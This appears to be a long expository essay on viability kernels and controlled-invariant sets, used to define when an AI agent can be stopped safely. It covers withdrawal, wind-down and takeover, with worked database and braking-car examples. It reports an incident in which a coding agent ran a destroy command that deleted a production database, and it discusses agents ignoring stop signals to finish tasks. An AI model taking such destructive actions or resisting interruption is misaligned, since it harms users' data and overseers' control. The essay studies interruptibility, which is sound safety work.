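# Viability kernels and controlled-invariant sets as a model of agents that can always be stopped safely

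## Why stopping an agent can itself cause harm, and how to describe this with states and actions

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, sending messages, editing files and spending money. Whoever deploys an agent will sometimes want to stop it, which raises the question of whether it can be stopped at that moment without harm. Viability theory and the theory of controlled invariance provide an exact way to state this question. These two branches of mathematics study when a controller can keep a system within given limits forever, and from which starting points. They were developed for machines, fisheries and economies, long before such agents existed.

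An agent that halts partway through a task leaves the world in an intermediate state, which may be worse than both the state it started from and the state it would have reached by finishing. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from December 2023, gives the example of an agent that is shut down while arranging a meeting for five people, after it has sent two of the invitations. Two people now expect a meeting that may never happen. OpenAI proposed that the agent prepare a fallback before it acts, in this case a script that tells the two invitees that the agent has terminated. OpenAI also acknowledged that fallbacks become harder to maintain as the agent's plans grow more complex, and that some might need so much judgment that a second agent would have to carry them out. In some cases, shutting down may do more harm than good, such as when a malfunctioning agent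 is nonetheless helping in a life-threatening emergency. An agent can also halt without anyone deciding that it should, because it crashes or loses its internet connection, so intermediate states matter even to people who never intend to shut it down.

Older industries have long faced this problem. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous activities, Perez (2026) contrasts an escalator with a chemical plant. Anyone may press the red button beside an escalator, and doing so is generally safe. Halting a plant abruptly may release heat, pressure and reactive material all at once, because the running process keeps them in check, so operators shut it down in a fixed order. Perez argues that software agents pose the same problem, since a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on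 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents, but leaves the safe retirement of an agent to future work. It lists what retirement would involve, including exporting or deleting data, revoking credentials, ending sub-agents and background tasks, releasing cloud resources, and keeping the evidence that auditors will want.

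The European Union's AI Act requires a high-risk system to have a stop button or something similar that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez points out that such provisions rarely specify what counts as a safe state.

In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, change his cloud servers through Terraform, a tool that builds infrastructure from a written plan and keeps a record of what it has built. The record was on his old computer, so when Terraform ran from the new one, it treated the existing system as absent and began to build everything again. Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) that he noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the operation midway, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

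The cancellation destroyed nothing, but it left a mixture of old and new resources that somebody had to sort out. During the cleanup, the agent replaced the current record with the old one and ran a command that destroys whatever the record lists. This deleted the production database, which held two and a half years of students' coursework, along with its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy on their side and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, traced the trouble to the set-up mistake on the new computer, and Grigorev blamed his own reliance on the agent. Both are surely right, and cancelling was sensible. The case illustrates that a halt can put people in a situation nobody had planned for, where the outcome depends on what they do next, but it is no evidence that stopping an agent destroys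 databases.

### The vocabulary

We need about six terms to describe this exactly. A *state* is everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what can happen next. For example, "halfway through the job" does not fully describe a state if the next hour goes well when a disk is nearly empty and badly when it is nearly full. The description must also include how full the disk is.

A *control* is an action chosen at a state by the agent or by whoever has taken over from it, and U is the set of available controls. Time runs in steps. If x(t) is the state at step t and u(t) the control somebody chooses there, the next state follows by a fixed rule f:

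x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

*Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues, 2018) uses this equation for hake and anchovy off Peru. The state is the biomass of each species, and the control is how hard the boats fish. For a software agent, a step might be one command.

The *default control*, written u0, is what happens when nobody acts. The system can still change under this control. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, explain the idea with ducklings on a river. A duckling can swim against the current, but if it does nothing it drifts downstream, in places towards a waterfall. They separate the default from every other option because they study the climate and the world economy, which people can influence only slightly and which change anyway. The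 same separation suits an agent. Switching it off stops its actions, but the queues, timers and other people's expectations continue.

A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the system passes through. A *policy* is a rule for choosing controls. It can be a schedule fixed in advance or, more usefully, a rule that chooses each control based on the current state. The starting state and the policy together determine the whole trajectory if nothing is random and nobody interferes.

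These terms also fit language-model agents fairly well. *ProbGuard* (2025), a system for monitoring such agents while they run, describes an agent and its environment with a single joint state, which actions move along a trajectory. It differs from the equation above only in that the same action in the same state may lead to different results. The example below leaves out chance because the main ideas can be explained without it.

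The last component is the *constraint set* K, the set of states that count as free of harm. People have to choose K, and they can choose badly. Membership in K depends only on the present, so the state of a car heading for a cliff edge can be in K because the car has not yet hit anything.

### An agent moves a database

Suppose an agent is moving an online service from an old database to a new one. During the move, customers' changes ("writes") cannot go to either database, so they collect in a queue of limited size. If nobody processes the queue, it overflows and the writes are lost. The agent could also take a shortcut by deleting the old system early and forwarding each customer's request by hand, one at a time. Or it could risk a fast bulk conversion that nobody can stop once it starts.

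The table gives every state and every control. A step lasts long enough for a neglected queue to overflow.

| State | Situation | In K? | If nobody acts (wait, u0) | Other controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | Old system live | yes | stays at O | start → M |
| M | Half-migrated, writes queuing | yes | → X | roll back → O; finish → N; shortcut → H; gamble → P |
| N | New system live | yes | stays at N | none |
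| H | Old system deleted, traffic relayed by hand | yes | → X | relay → stays at H |
| P | Bulk conversion running, data still intact | yes | → Q | every action → Q |
| Q | Conversion nearly over, data still intact | yes | → X | every action → X |
| X | Data lost | no | stays at X | every action → X |

K is every state but X, since losing the data is the only harm in the example, and X is permanent. (Grigorev was luckier than this, though only because Amazon had a copy that he could not see.)

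Under the policy "start at O, finish at M, wait at N", the trajectory from O is O, M, N, N and so on, and no harm occurs. If somebody switches the agent off just after the first step and nobody takes its place, the trajectory becomes O, M, X. The agent did nothing worse in the second case than in the first, and the person who switched it off may have had an excellent reason. Switching it off one step earlier or later would have lost no data.

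*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates test scenarios for language-model agents, includes a family of scenarios about interruption, in settings that range from warehouses and laboratories to medication dispensing and construction equipment. An agent passes if, after a stop signal, it only observes, pauses, holds or cancels pending operations, saves its place, reports and waits for permission to resume. It fails if it goes on changing things or executes operations from the queue. This is a reasonable test of obedience, but it assumes that pausing is harmless. At M, an agent that paused and waited would pass but lose the customers' data, while one that saved the data by finishing the migration would fail, because finishing involves writing out the queue. The harm a halt does depends on the state in which it occurs, and a rule that never mentions the state can't account for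 it. This doesn't show that agents should ignore stop signals, since an agent allowed to finish whatever it considers important is also a worry.

### Where the mathematics comes from

The oldest root is a theorem that the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. It concerns a system that moves continuously and has no controls at all, and it settles when a trajectory that starts inside a region can never leave. Describe the region as the set C of points x where some function h(x) is at least zero, so that h is zero on the edge. Then, in the form that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give it,

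C is invariant if and only if dh/dt ≥ 0 at every point on the edge of C.

Nagumo's theorem requires that the system's velocity not point outwards wherever the system touches the edge of the set. Blanchini and Miani (2008), in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control*, illustrate this with a circle and a square. On a circle, one compares the velocity with the direction that points straight out. A square has no single outward direction at its corners, but the theorem covers those too. Several mathematicians later rediscovered the result, including Bony and Brezis around 1970. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) extends it to a stricter kind of invariance that tolerates small perturbations of the motion.

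The theorem does not apply directly to the database example, which changes in discrete steps. A continuous trajectory has to cross the edge of a region to leave it, so it is enough to check the edge. A system that moves in steps can jump from anywhere inside the region to somewhere outside, so for such an agent we have to check every state. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues make this point about fish stocks, where conditions at the frontier matter most in continuous time but are not enough in discrete time.

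Researchers began to include controls a generation after Nagumo. In 1969 Giuseppe Basile and Giovanni Marro defined the subspaces within which a suitable input can keep a linear system. Dimitri Bertsekas then studied more general regions. He published a paper with Ian Rhodes in 1971 on reaching target sets in the worst case, and another in 1972 on keeping a system in a region indefinitely by feedback, which means choosing each control based on the current state. Blanchini and Miani trace most of the material in their book to work from the early 1970s on a special kind of dynamic game. They add that people abandoned these methods because computers were too weak, and that better machines made the methods worth reviving.

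Jean-Pierre Aubin began viability theory in 1976 with the title of Jacques Monod's *Chance and Necessity* in mind. He represented chance as a system that may develop in several ways from the same state, and necessity as a set of constraints that the system must never violate. His textbook followed in 1991. Aubin was thinking of economies and living things at least as much as machines, and Kittel and colleagues list applications ranging from fisheries and forests to competition between languages. Yet he built on the same foundation as the engineers, Nagumo's theorem. *The method of characteristics revisited* (Aubin, 1999) opens with a chapter on this theorem as the basic test of whether a set is viable.

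The two traditions arrived at the same set under different names. Engineers call it the largest controlled-invariant set, or sometimes the infinite-time reachability set, and Aubin's school calls it the viability kernel. The smaller sets from which one can build it also have two names, "weakly invariant" and "viability domain", which Ocaña Anaya and colleagues give as alternatives in a single definition. The two literatures now largely overlap. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) treats a viability kernel as a maximal invariant set in a proof about a system with disturbances and time running backwards, and *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) cites Bertsekas's two papers alongside Aubin's book.

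### The question

Roughly, the viability kernel of K is the set of all states in K from which some sequence of controls keeps the system in K forever. It is an attractive candidate for the "safe state" that the law requires but does not define. If an agent never leaves the kernel, there is a way to continue without harm at every step, whether the agent or somebody else carries it out.

But being able to continue without harm may not mean being able to stop. Switching the agent off at M loses the data, and anyone who wants to save them has to take further action in time. Whether the agent "can be stopped" at M, and so whether "stoppable at every step" means the same as "always in the viability kernel", seems to depend on how much activity the word "stop" may cover. These questions are about what is possible in the world, which is separate from whether the agent would let anyone stop it.

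## The viability kernel: the states from which harm can be avoided forever

The viability kernel contains states like M, where the migration is half done and the agent can still preserve the customers' data by rolling back or finishing. It excludes states like P, where the bulk conversion is running and the data, though still intact, can no longer be saved.

Its definition rests on a simpler one. A *viability domain* is a set D of states in K such that

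for every state x in D, there is a control u in U with f(x, u) in D.

From any state in D, some action keeps the system in D at the next step. Engineers call a set with this property controlled-invariant, and a viability domain is a controlled-invariant set that lies entirely in K. The *viability kernel*, Viab(K), is the largest viability domain in K.

In the database example, {N} is a viability domain, because the new system stays live if nobody does anything. The set {O, M} is another, because the old system can stay as it is and the agent can roll back from M to O. The set {M} alone is not a viability domain, because every control at M leads to another state.

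### Why a largest one exists

The viability domains in K have a largest member because any union of them, even of infinitely many, is also a viability domain. Any state x in the union belongs to at least one of the domains, say D. Some control leads from x into D, and therefore into the union. The union of all the viability domains in K is thus a viability domain that contains every other one. This proof assumes nothing about f, U or K, although the result may be the empty set.

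The intersection of two viability domains may not be a viability domain. {O, M} and {M, N} are both viability domains, but their intersection, {M}, is not. Two operators may agree that M is safe while one is counting on rolling back and the other on finishing.

This definition matches the rough one given earlier, which used endless safe trajectories. From any state in a viability domain, one can choose a control that keeps the next state in the domain, and repeating this at every step gives an endless safe trajectory. Conversely, if a state has an endless safe trajectory, so does the next state along it, so the states with such trajectories form a viability domain.

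It also follows that a single policy is enough for the whole kernel. For each state in the kernel, the policy always uses the same control, chosen to keep the system in the kernel. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, showed that if any policy, even one that changes with time, can keep a system in a region forever, then a policy that depends only on the current state can too.

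### Finding the kernel by elimination

We could look for the kernel by testing every subset of K, but even six states have 64 subsets. It is quicker to start with the whole of K and repeatedly throw out the states that cannot belong:

K(0) = K

K(n+1) = the states x in K(n) for which some control u gives f(x, u) in K(n)

For the database, this takes three rounds.

| Round | States at the start | State that falls | Reason |
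|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O, M, N, H, P, Q | Q | every action leads to X, outside K |
| 2 | O, M, N, H, P | P | every action leads to Q, which has fallen |
| 3 | O, M, N, H | none | O and N can wait, M can finish, H can relay |

Once a round removes nothing, no later round will, and the remaining states are the kernel. They form a viability domain because each has a control that leads to a remaining state. The procedure also removes no state that belongs in the kernel. If a viability domain lies in K(n), each of its states has a control leading into the domain, and therefore into K(n), so it is kept in that round. With finitely many states, the procedure always ends, because every round except the last removes at least one.

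At P and Q the database still contains every record, but every sequence of controls from either state ends at X. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) calls such states "unviable" and points out that a system which has left the kernel can return to it only by way of a failure. If some sequence of controls led safely from P back to M, P would have an endless safe trajectory and would belong to the kernel. An alarm that goes off at P or Q, before any data disappear, is therefore already too late. The last chance to prevent the loss is at M, before the agent takes the gamble.

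The elimination also identifies the *viable controls* at each state, which Ocaña Anaya's group, in the work on Peruvian fisheries mentioned earlier, define as those that lead back into the kernel. At M, rolling back, finishing and the shortcut are viable, but waiting and the gamble are not. At H, only relaying is viable. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, observe that a policy can avoid failure from every state in the kernel only if it uses viable controls exclusively. A policy with even a small chance of taking the gamble at M does not meet this condition.

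Heim and Spröwitz studied a simple model of a runner, a mass on a springy leg. At the top of each hop the runner chooses the angle at which the leg will land, and it fails if the body hits the ground or the motion reverses. They computed a grid of 800 by 800 combinations of state and angle and found that almost every choice that avoided an immediate fall also allowed the runner to continue forever. Looking one step ahead is therefore nearly enough for a system like this. It works less well for the database, and I see no general reason to expect software agents to resemble the runner.

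They also compared two leg designs that had the same kernel, though one had many more viable actions. A state needs only one viable action to belong to the kernel, so membership does not indicate how much room for error there is. Massiani and colleagues found that agents rewarded during training for keeping their actions varied stayed away from states with few viable actions, but took longer to reach their goal.

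### From n steps to forever

K(n) is the set of states from which some sequence of controls keeps the system in K for at least n more steps. Q is in K(0) but not K(1), since the next step destroys the data. P is in K(1) but not K(2). The sets never get larger as n grows, because a state that is safe for ten more steps is also safe for nine.

Even though no software agent runs forever, using a finite-horizon kernel in place of the viability kernel can lead an agent into a trap. For example, an agent that accepts any action whose next state is in K(1) would accept the gamble at M, since P is in K(1), but at P no action passes the same check. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, describe this problem in miniature race cars. Their planner generated many short trajectories, discarded those that left the track, and chose the one that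 made the most progress. Often the car could not continue from the end of that trajectory without leaving the track. They solved this by allowing only trajectories that stayed in the viability kernel, though the solution was only as reliable as the planner's simplified model of the car.

Every state in the kernel is in K(n) for every n, but a state can be in every K(n) without being in the kernel. Suppose an agent has to put the only copy of some data on a rented server. At the starting state, A, it chooses how many days to pay for, and it may choose any whole number. It can't extend the rental or copy the data later, and the data are lost when the rental ends. For any n, the agent can keep the data for n days by paying for n days, so A belongs to every K(n). But the data are eventually lost whatever number it picks, so the kernel is empty.

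Bertsekas gave examples of this kind on the number line in 1972. He explained that from a state in the intersection, a controller can keep the system safe for any number of steps fixed in advance, but the right controls may depend on that number. The agent at A, for example, has to know the number of steps before it chooses its control.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the intersection equals the kernel under three conditions:

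- K is closed, meaning that it includes its own edge.
- The set of controls is compact, which for a set of numbers means closed and bounded.
- The next state depends continuously on the current state and the control.

The theorem also covers random transitions, but the argument is easiest to follow without them. Take a state x that is in every K(n). For each n, some controls lead from x into K(n), and the set of these controls can only shrink as n grows. The three conditions guarantee that these non-empty, shrinking sets share at least one control. This control leads to a state that is also in every K(n). The intersection is therefore a viability domain, and since it contains the kernel, it must be the kernel.

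The rental violates the condition on controls. The agent must pay for at least about ten days to be safe for ten, and at least about a hundred to be safe for a hundred, so no number of days is enough for every period. If the landlord capped rentals at a year, A would drop out of K(n) once n passed that limit, and the intersection would be empty, like the kernel. Liniger and Lygeros state the limit theorem for any closed K without requiring compactness, and the rental appears to be a counterexample to that version. Their cars are unaffected because they choose from a finite list of velocities.

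Finite sets always satisfy the conditions, so Bertsekas concluded that any solution on a digital computer reaches the kernel after finitely many rounds. In principle this applies to software agents, although the number of rounds and states may be far too large to handle (later sections cover how people compute kernels in practice).

When the state varies continuously, states on the edge of the kernel may or may not belong to it. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) lists conditions under which they do. In discrete time, these conditions are much like the three above. In continuous time, the conditions also require the velocities available at each state to form a convex set, so that any weighted average of two available velocities is also available.

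### A car braking before a wall

A car is travelling at speed s straight towards a wall at distance d. The driver can brake at any rate up to a maximum a, but can't steer or accelerate. The state is the pair (d, s), and K is the set of states with d ≥ 0, meaning the car has not gone through the wall.

At full braking the car stops after s/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is s/2, so it covers s²/(2a). The viability kernel is therefore the set of states with

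s² ≤ 2ad.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses the stopping-distance formula, speed squared divided by twice the maximum braking, to describe the region in which a braking task can be solved at all. At 20 metres per second, with maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. At twice the speed, it needs 160 metres.

To show that this set is the kernel, we have to check both sides of its edge. Each metre of full braking reduces both s² and 2ad by 2a, so a car that satisfies the inequality continues to satisfy it until it stops. A car that violates it hits the wall, because no control stops it in a shorter distance than full braking. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, find the edge in the same way, by considering the most cautious driver, who always brakes as hard as possible. A less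 cautious driver who is 100 metres from the wall can coast for a while, and full braking becomes the only viable control when exactly 40 metres are left.

The finite-horizon kernels are just as easy to work out. If the car brakes fully for T seconds and is still moving, it covers sT − aT²/2. At 20 metres per second, this gives the following distances.

| Time the car must stay safe | Distance it needs |
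|---|---|
| 1 second | 17.5 m |
| 2 seconds | 30 m |
| 3 seconds | 37.5 m |
| 4 seconds or more | 40 m |

A car 38 metres from the wall passes a three-second check with half a metre to spare, but even if the driver brakes fully from the start, it hits the wall after about 3.1 seconds at roughly 4.5 metres per second.

Yang and colleagues simulated a controller that braked as little as it could while keeping the car clear of the wall for the next n steps, each a tenth of a second long. When n was small, the controller treated some states as safe even though a crash was already unavoidable. It also crashed from states inside the kernel because it braked too late. At n = 10, both errors had almost disappeared. A car that takes longer to stop needs a larger n, and the car in the table takes four seconds, or forty of these steps.

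Even the simple formula depends on how one models the car. In the simulation, the car keeps its old speed until the end of each step, so at 20 metres per second it travels about a metre further before stopping, and the table's car would need 41 metres.

### Sets that are easy to confuse with the kernel

Several other sets also have a claim to the name "safe". The table gives them for both examples.

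| Set | Database | Car |
|---|---|---|
| K: no harm so far | O, M, N, H, P, Q | d ≥ 0 |
| Viability kernel: some sequence of controls avoids harm forever | O, M, N, H | s² ≤ 2ad |
| States safe under one fixed policy | O, M, N, if the policy is "start at O, finish at M, otherwise wait" | s² ≤ ad, if the policy is "always brake at half strength" |
| Invariance kernel: every sequence of controls avoids harm forever | N | s = 0 |
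| Doomed states: in K, but outside the kernel | P, Q | s² > 2ad |

The distinction between the kernel and the states that are safe under one policy is probably the most important one for AI agents, since a trained agent with fixed behaviour amounts to a single policy. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) defines a policy's "feasible set" as the states from which that policy satisfies the constraints forever with probability one. Yang and colleagues prove that this set always lies inside the largest possible one, the viability kernel. The policy's set can be much smaller. H is in the kernel because somebody could relay the traffic, but the policy in the table waits at H and loses the data.

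Yang and colleagues also trained a car to brake by reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves through trial and error. After 10 rounds of training, the car was safe from only a small region of states and crashed from high speeds. After 10,000 rounds, its safe region was close to that of the best controller. The kernel was the same throughout, because it depends on the brakes and the wall, not on the policy. An agent in the kernel therefore has a safe way to continue, but it may not find it or take it.

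The *invariance kernel* errs in the opposite direction, because it contains only the states from which harm is impossible whatever anyone does. Aubin's *Smallest Lyapunov Functions of Differential Inclusions* treats the viability kernel as the largest closed viability domain in a given set, and the invariance kernel as the largest closed invariance domain. N is in the invariance kernel only because the example gives the agent nothing to do there. If the agent had permission to delete the new database, the invariance kernel would be empty. Any agent with enough access to be useful can probably do some damage from almost anywhere, so the invariance kernel is too strict a standard for an agent's own actions. It better suits influences that nobody controls, where every possibility has to be safe. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) uses it in that role, and a section below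 covers disturbances.

The elimination procedure gives deadlines for doomed states. A state eliminated in round n leaves K after at most n steps, whatever anyone does, so Q has one step left and P has two. State A in the rental example is again an exception, because it is doomed but never eliminated, and so has no deadline until the agent chooses one. Action can still reduce the harm from a doomed state. The car at 38 metres hits the wall at 4.5 metres per second if the driver brakes and at 20 if he doesn't. The kernel doesn't capture this difference because K divides states only into harmless and harmful.

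### What an empty kernel means

If the kernel is empty, no controller can keep the system in K forever, whichever state it starts from. Aubin's *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* gives a stronger result for a continuous system without controls in a compact K. If the kernel is empty, there is a finite time by which every trajectory has left K. Aubin calls the states from which the system stays in K longest the "viability core". These are the best states to start from when leaving K is inevitable but delaying it is useful.

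The simplest way to show that a kernel is not empty is to find a state in K where the system can stay forever. Such a state is a viability domain by itself, as N is. *Viable harvest of monotone bioeconomic models* (2009) uses the existence of a suitable steady state to derive practical conditions of this type for fisheries. When there are only finitely many states, a nonempty kernel must contain either such a state or a loop, because an endless trajectory must eventually revisit a state.

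A kernel may be empty because whoever chose K asked for too much. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues require a minimum stock of each fish species and a minimum catch. They show that if each species can still replace itself when stocks and catches are at their minimums, the elimination ends after one round, leaving the states from which the minimum catch would not push next year's stocks below their minimums. But if people insisted on a catch larger than the fish could replace at any stock level, no policy would meet both requirements for long, and they would have to lower the catch or accept fewer fish.

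For a software agent, the most likely reason for an empty kernel may be the requirement to stay in K forever. Suppose K requires the service to stay online and the agent to stay within a fixed budget, while the servers cost money every day. Then the system must eventually leave K from every state, even O and N, for reasons unrelated to the migration. A finite horizon would avoid this problem, but it could count a state as safe when harm is already unavoidable, as with the car at 38 metres. I think it is better to expand K to include a state in which the agent has closed the service, returned the customers' data and cancelled the servers. The system can stay in that state without spending money, so the kernel now contains it, along with every state from which the agent can still afford to reach it.

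## Three kinds of stopping and the set of states each one requires

The viability kernel of the database example is {O, M, N, H}, and these four states make very different demands on the people in charge. At O and N they can switch the agent off and go home. At M somebody must first roll back or finish, and at H somebody must relay the traffic forever. The claim that an agent is "stoppable" in all four rests on this argument:

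1. Harm can be written as leaving K. A course of events is harmless if and only if the state stays in K at every step.
2. Stopping an agent means replacing its policy with a safe one.
3. Whoever takes over knows this safe policy, has it ready at the moment of the stop, and runs it for as long as needed.
4. Therefore, people can stop an agent without harm exactly when its state is in Viab(K).

The word "exactly" covers two claims. The first is that no way of stopping the agent avoids harm from a state outside the kernel, because every sequence of controls eventually takes the system out of K. This claim is much easier to defend, since it needs only the premise about harm. The second is that somebody can stop the agent safely from any state inside the kernel. A safe policy exists from each of these states, but concluding that somebody can use it requires the other two premises.

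### Can every harm be written as leaving K?

Some harm accumulates. A minute without service bothers nobody and a thousand minutes may ruin a business, yet no single minute is the harmful one. The reply is to add a running total z to the state. If c(x, u) is the cost of using control u at state x, then

z(t+1) = z(t) + c(x(t), u(t)),

and the new constraint set contains the pairs (x, z) with x in K and z below some limit. Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, treat time and inertia in the same way. If a system changes on a schedule, they add a clock to the state, and if a rower can change only a boat's acceleration, they add its velocity.

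This can change which states are safe. Suppose relaying traffic at H takes one hour of staff time per step, and using more than 500 hours in total counts as harm. Then H is outside the kernel even before any hours have been used. M stays in the kernel as long as there is time left to roll back.

Harm also comes in degrees, which K does not represent. The chapter *Viability and Capturability* in the textbook *Viability Theory* finds the largest size a sequence ever reaches by adding a constant y to the state and looking for the smallest y that the sequence never exceeds. The same method, applied to a measure of harm, gives the smallest y for which some policy keeps the harm at or below y forever. This is the lowest peak harm achievable from a given state. For the car 38 metres from the wall, with harm measured by the speed of the collision, this peak is about 4.5 metres per second.

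Open obligations are harder to model. When OpenAI's scheduling agent halts after sending two of five invitations, nothing bad has happened yet. If the meeting has a date, we can include the promise and its date in the state and define K so that the state leaves it if the date passes with the promise unkept. But a promise to refund a customer "eventually" is never broken at any particular step, so no choice of K can express it. We can set a deadline for the refund. Alternatively, we can restrict the shelter to states from which the default control alone keeps the system in K forever with no promise open, so that an agent that still owes a refund does not count as having finished closing down.

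Finally, some harms depend on history, such as misleading a customer who relies on an earlier message. We can add the relevant history to the state too, and in principle the state could be the whole history. The premise therefore still holds, but partly by definition. The people who choose the state and K have to anticipate the harms, and they will leave out any they didn't think of.

### What takes the agent's place

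Stopping an agent means replacing its policy with another. This holds even when the agent ceases to act, because ceasing to act is the policy of applying the default control u0 at every step. The disagreement is over which replacement policies count as a stop.

- *Withdrawal* allows only u0, starting at once.
- *Wind-down* allows any closing procedure that ends after finitely many steps and stays in K, provided that u0 is enough from then on.
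- *Takeover* allows any policy, including one that has to act forever.

Engineers make a similar distinction for machines. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* describes three categories in NFPA 79, an American safety standard for industrial machinery. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop halts the machine under control and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop also halts it under control but leaves the power on. According to Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)*, a note from a maker of motor drives on the corresponding European standard, a motor may coast after a category 0 stop, whereas after a category 2 stop the drive keeps all its control functions and monitors the motor's position. Category 2 resembles takeover in that something has to keep operating after the stop, but the machine stands still, whereas the traffic at H never does.

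Takeover can fairly be called stopping, even though somebody must relay traffic forever, because people often want to remove a particular agent without ending the activity. When a co-pilot takes the controls from a captain who has fallen ill, the captain has stopped flying even though the plane is still in the air. But if the replacement is another AI agent, people may want to stop that one too. At H they can do so only by supplying yet another replacement, because some agent must always relay the traffic.

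### The set for each kind of stopping

Withdrawal is harmless exactly when the state is in the *shelter* S, the set of states from which the system stays in K forever under u0 alone. Wind-down requires the state to be in the *capture basin of the shelter* C, the set of states from which some sequence of controls brings the system to S in finite time without leaving K. Takeover requires only that the state be in the viability kernel.

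| Kind of stopping | Set it requires | Database | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Shelter, S | O, N | s = 0 |
| Wind-down | Capture basin of the shelter, C | O, M, N | s² ≤ 2ad |
| Takeover | Viability kernel, Viab(K) | O, M, N, H | s² ≤ 2ad |

The car's default control applies no braking. The car then rolls at a constant speed, so a driver can safely do nothing only if the car is already stationary.

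Each set contains the one before:

S ⊆ C ⊆ Viab(K).

A state in S reaches S in zero steps, so it is in C. From a state in C, following the controls that lead to S and then using u0 from then on gives a trajectory that never leaves K, so the state is in Viab(K). Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin (2016), in *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel*, prove the second inclusion, C ⊆ Viab(K), for continuous-time systems by joining two control functions in this way. Their target can be any part of the kernel, whether or not the system is safe to leave alone there.

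S can differ from C, and C can differ from the kernel. M is in C because rolling back or finishing leads to the shelter, but it is not in S because waiting there loses the data. H is in the kernel but not in C, because relaying leads only back to H and waiting leads to X. People can keep the data safe at H indefinitely by relaying, but they can never safely leave the system unattended.

A rule that only keeps the agent in the kernel permits it to take the shortcut at M to H, because the shortcut is a viable control. Once the agent takes it, the data remain safe, but no one can switch everything off without losing them. A rule that keeps the agent in C forbids the shortcut.

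A rule that keeps the agent in S forbids even the first step of the migration, since the only way forward from O is through M. This would rule out a lot of useful work, but engineers can sometimes enlarge the shelter by changing what happens when nobody acts. Suppose a timer, independent of the agent, rolls the migration back if the agent stops responding. Waiting at M now leads to O, so M is in the shelter too. OpenAI's fallback script for the half-arranged meeting would have the same effect if it ran without the agent. However, this approach depends on the timer working, and the timer may sometimes undo a migration that was going well.

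### Known, ready and run for as long as needed

The definition of the kernel guarantees that a safe policy exists, but not that anyone knows it. This is a small problem if somebody has computed the kernel, because the algorithm in *Viability and Capturability* also lists the viable controls at every state, and the successor only has to pick from them. It is a larger problem if people merely believe that a safe policy must exist.

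The successor may also be unable to do everything the agent can. An engineer on call might be able to roll back a migration but not relay thousands of requests by hand. Computing the kernel with the successor's controls instead of the agent's accounts for this difference. A later chapter of the same textbook, *Viability and Capturability Properties of Evolutionary Systems*, proves that removing options never enlarges a viability kernel. Without relaying, the kernel of the database example shrinks to {O, M, N}. The successor may have extra powers, such as the authority to ask a cloud provider for a lost copy, and these can enlarge the kernel.

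Readiness matters even more. Heitzig and colleagues assume that one can switch at once to any trajectory the controls allow, whereas people need time to notice a stop, log in and understand the situation. Suppose that for one step after the stop nobody acts. Takeover is then safe only at a state x in K for which

f(x, u0) is in Viab(K).

In the database example, only O and N meet this condition. If the handover starts in M or H, the data are lost before the successor arrives, so one step of delay shrinks the takeover set to the shelter. One can defend the premise by including a countdown to the successor's arrival in the state, so that the kernel of the enlarged system accounts for the delay. This works if people know how long the handover takes and the agent does nothing in the meantime.

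The policy must also run for as long as needed, which at H means forever. No person can promise that. An organisation can work in shifts, but each shift must hand over to the next without a break. Heitzig and colleagues discuss a planetary-scale case in which people cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight instead of cutting emissions. The climate might stay within acceptable limits while the programme ran, but if a global crisis or technical failure interrupted it, very rapid and catastrophic warming would follow.

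The argument holds for takeover if K and the state include everything that matters and the kernel is the one for the actual successor, with its actual delay. Wind-down needs a successor only for a limited time, or not at all if the agent carries out the closing procedure itself, and withdrawal doesn't need one.

### Shelters, glades, lakes and backwaters

The distinction between states that are safe by themselves and states that someone has to keep safe comes from Heitzig and colleagues, who wanted to know which states of the Earth and its economy are safe if the policies that protect them lapse. Their picture is a river like that of the ducklings, with a sunny, desirable side and a dark, undesirable one, and with humanity in a boat that can float or be rowed. The sunny states in which people can avoid the dark forever fall into four regions:

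- In a *shelter*, the boat stays in the sun without rowing, as at O and N.
- In a *glade*, people have to row, but they can reach a shelter without leaving the sun, as at M.
- In a *backwater*, they can stay in the sun by rowing but can never reach a shelter, as at H.
- In a *lake*, they can stay in the sun by rowing, and they can also reach a shelter, but only by way of the dark.

The shelters and glades together correspond to the capture basin C, and all four regions to the viability kernel.

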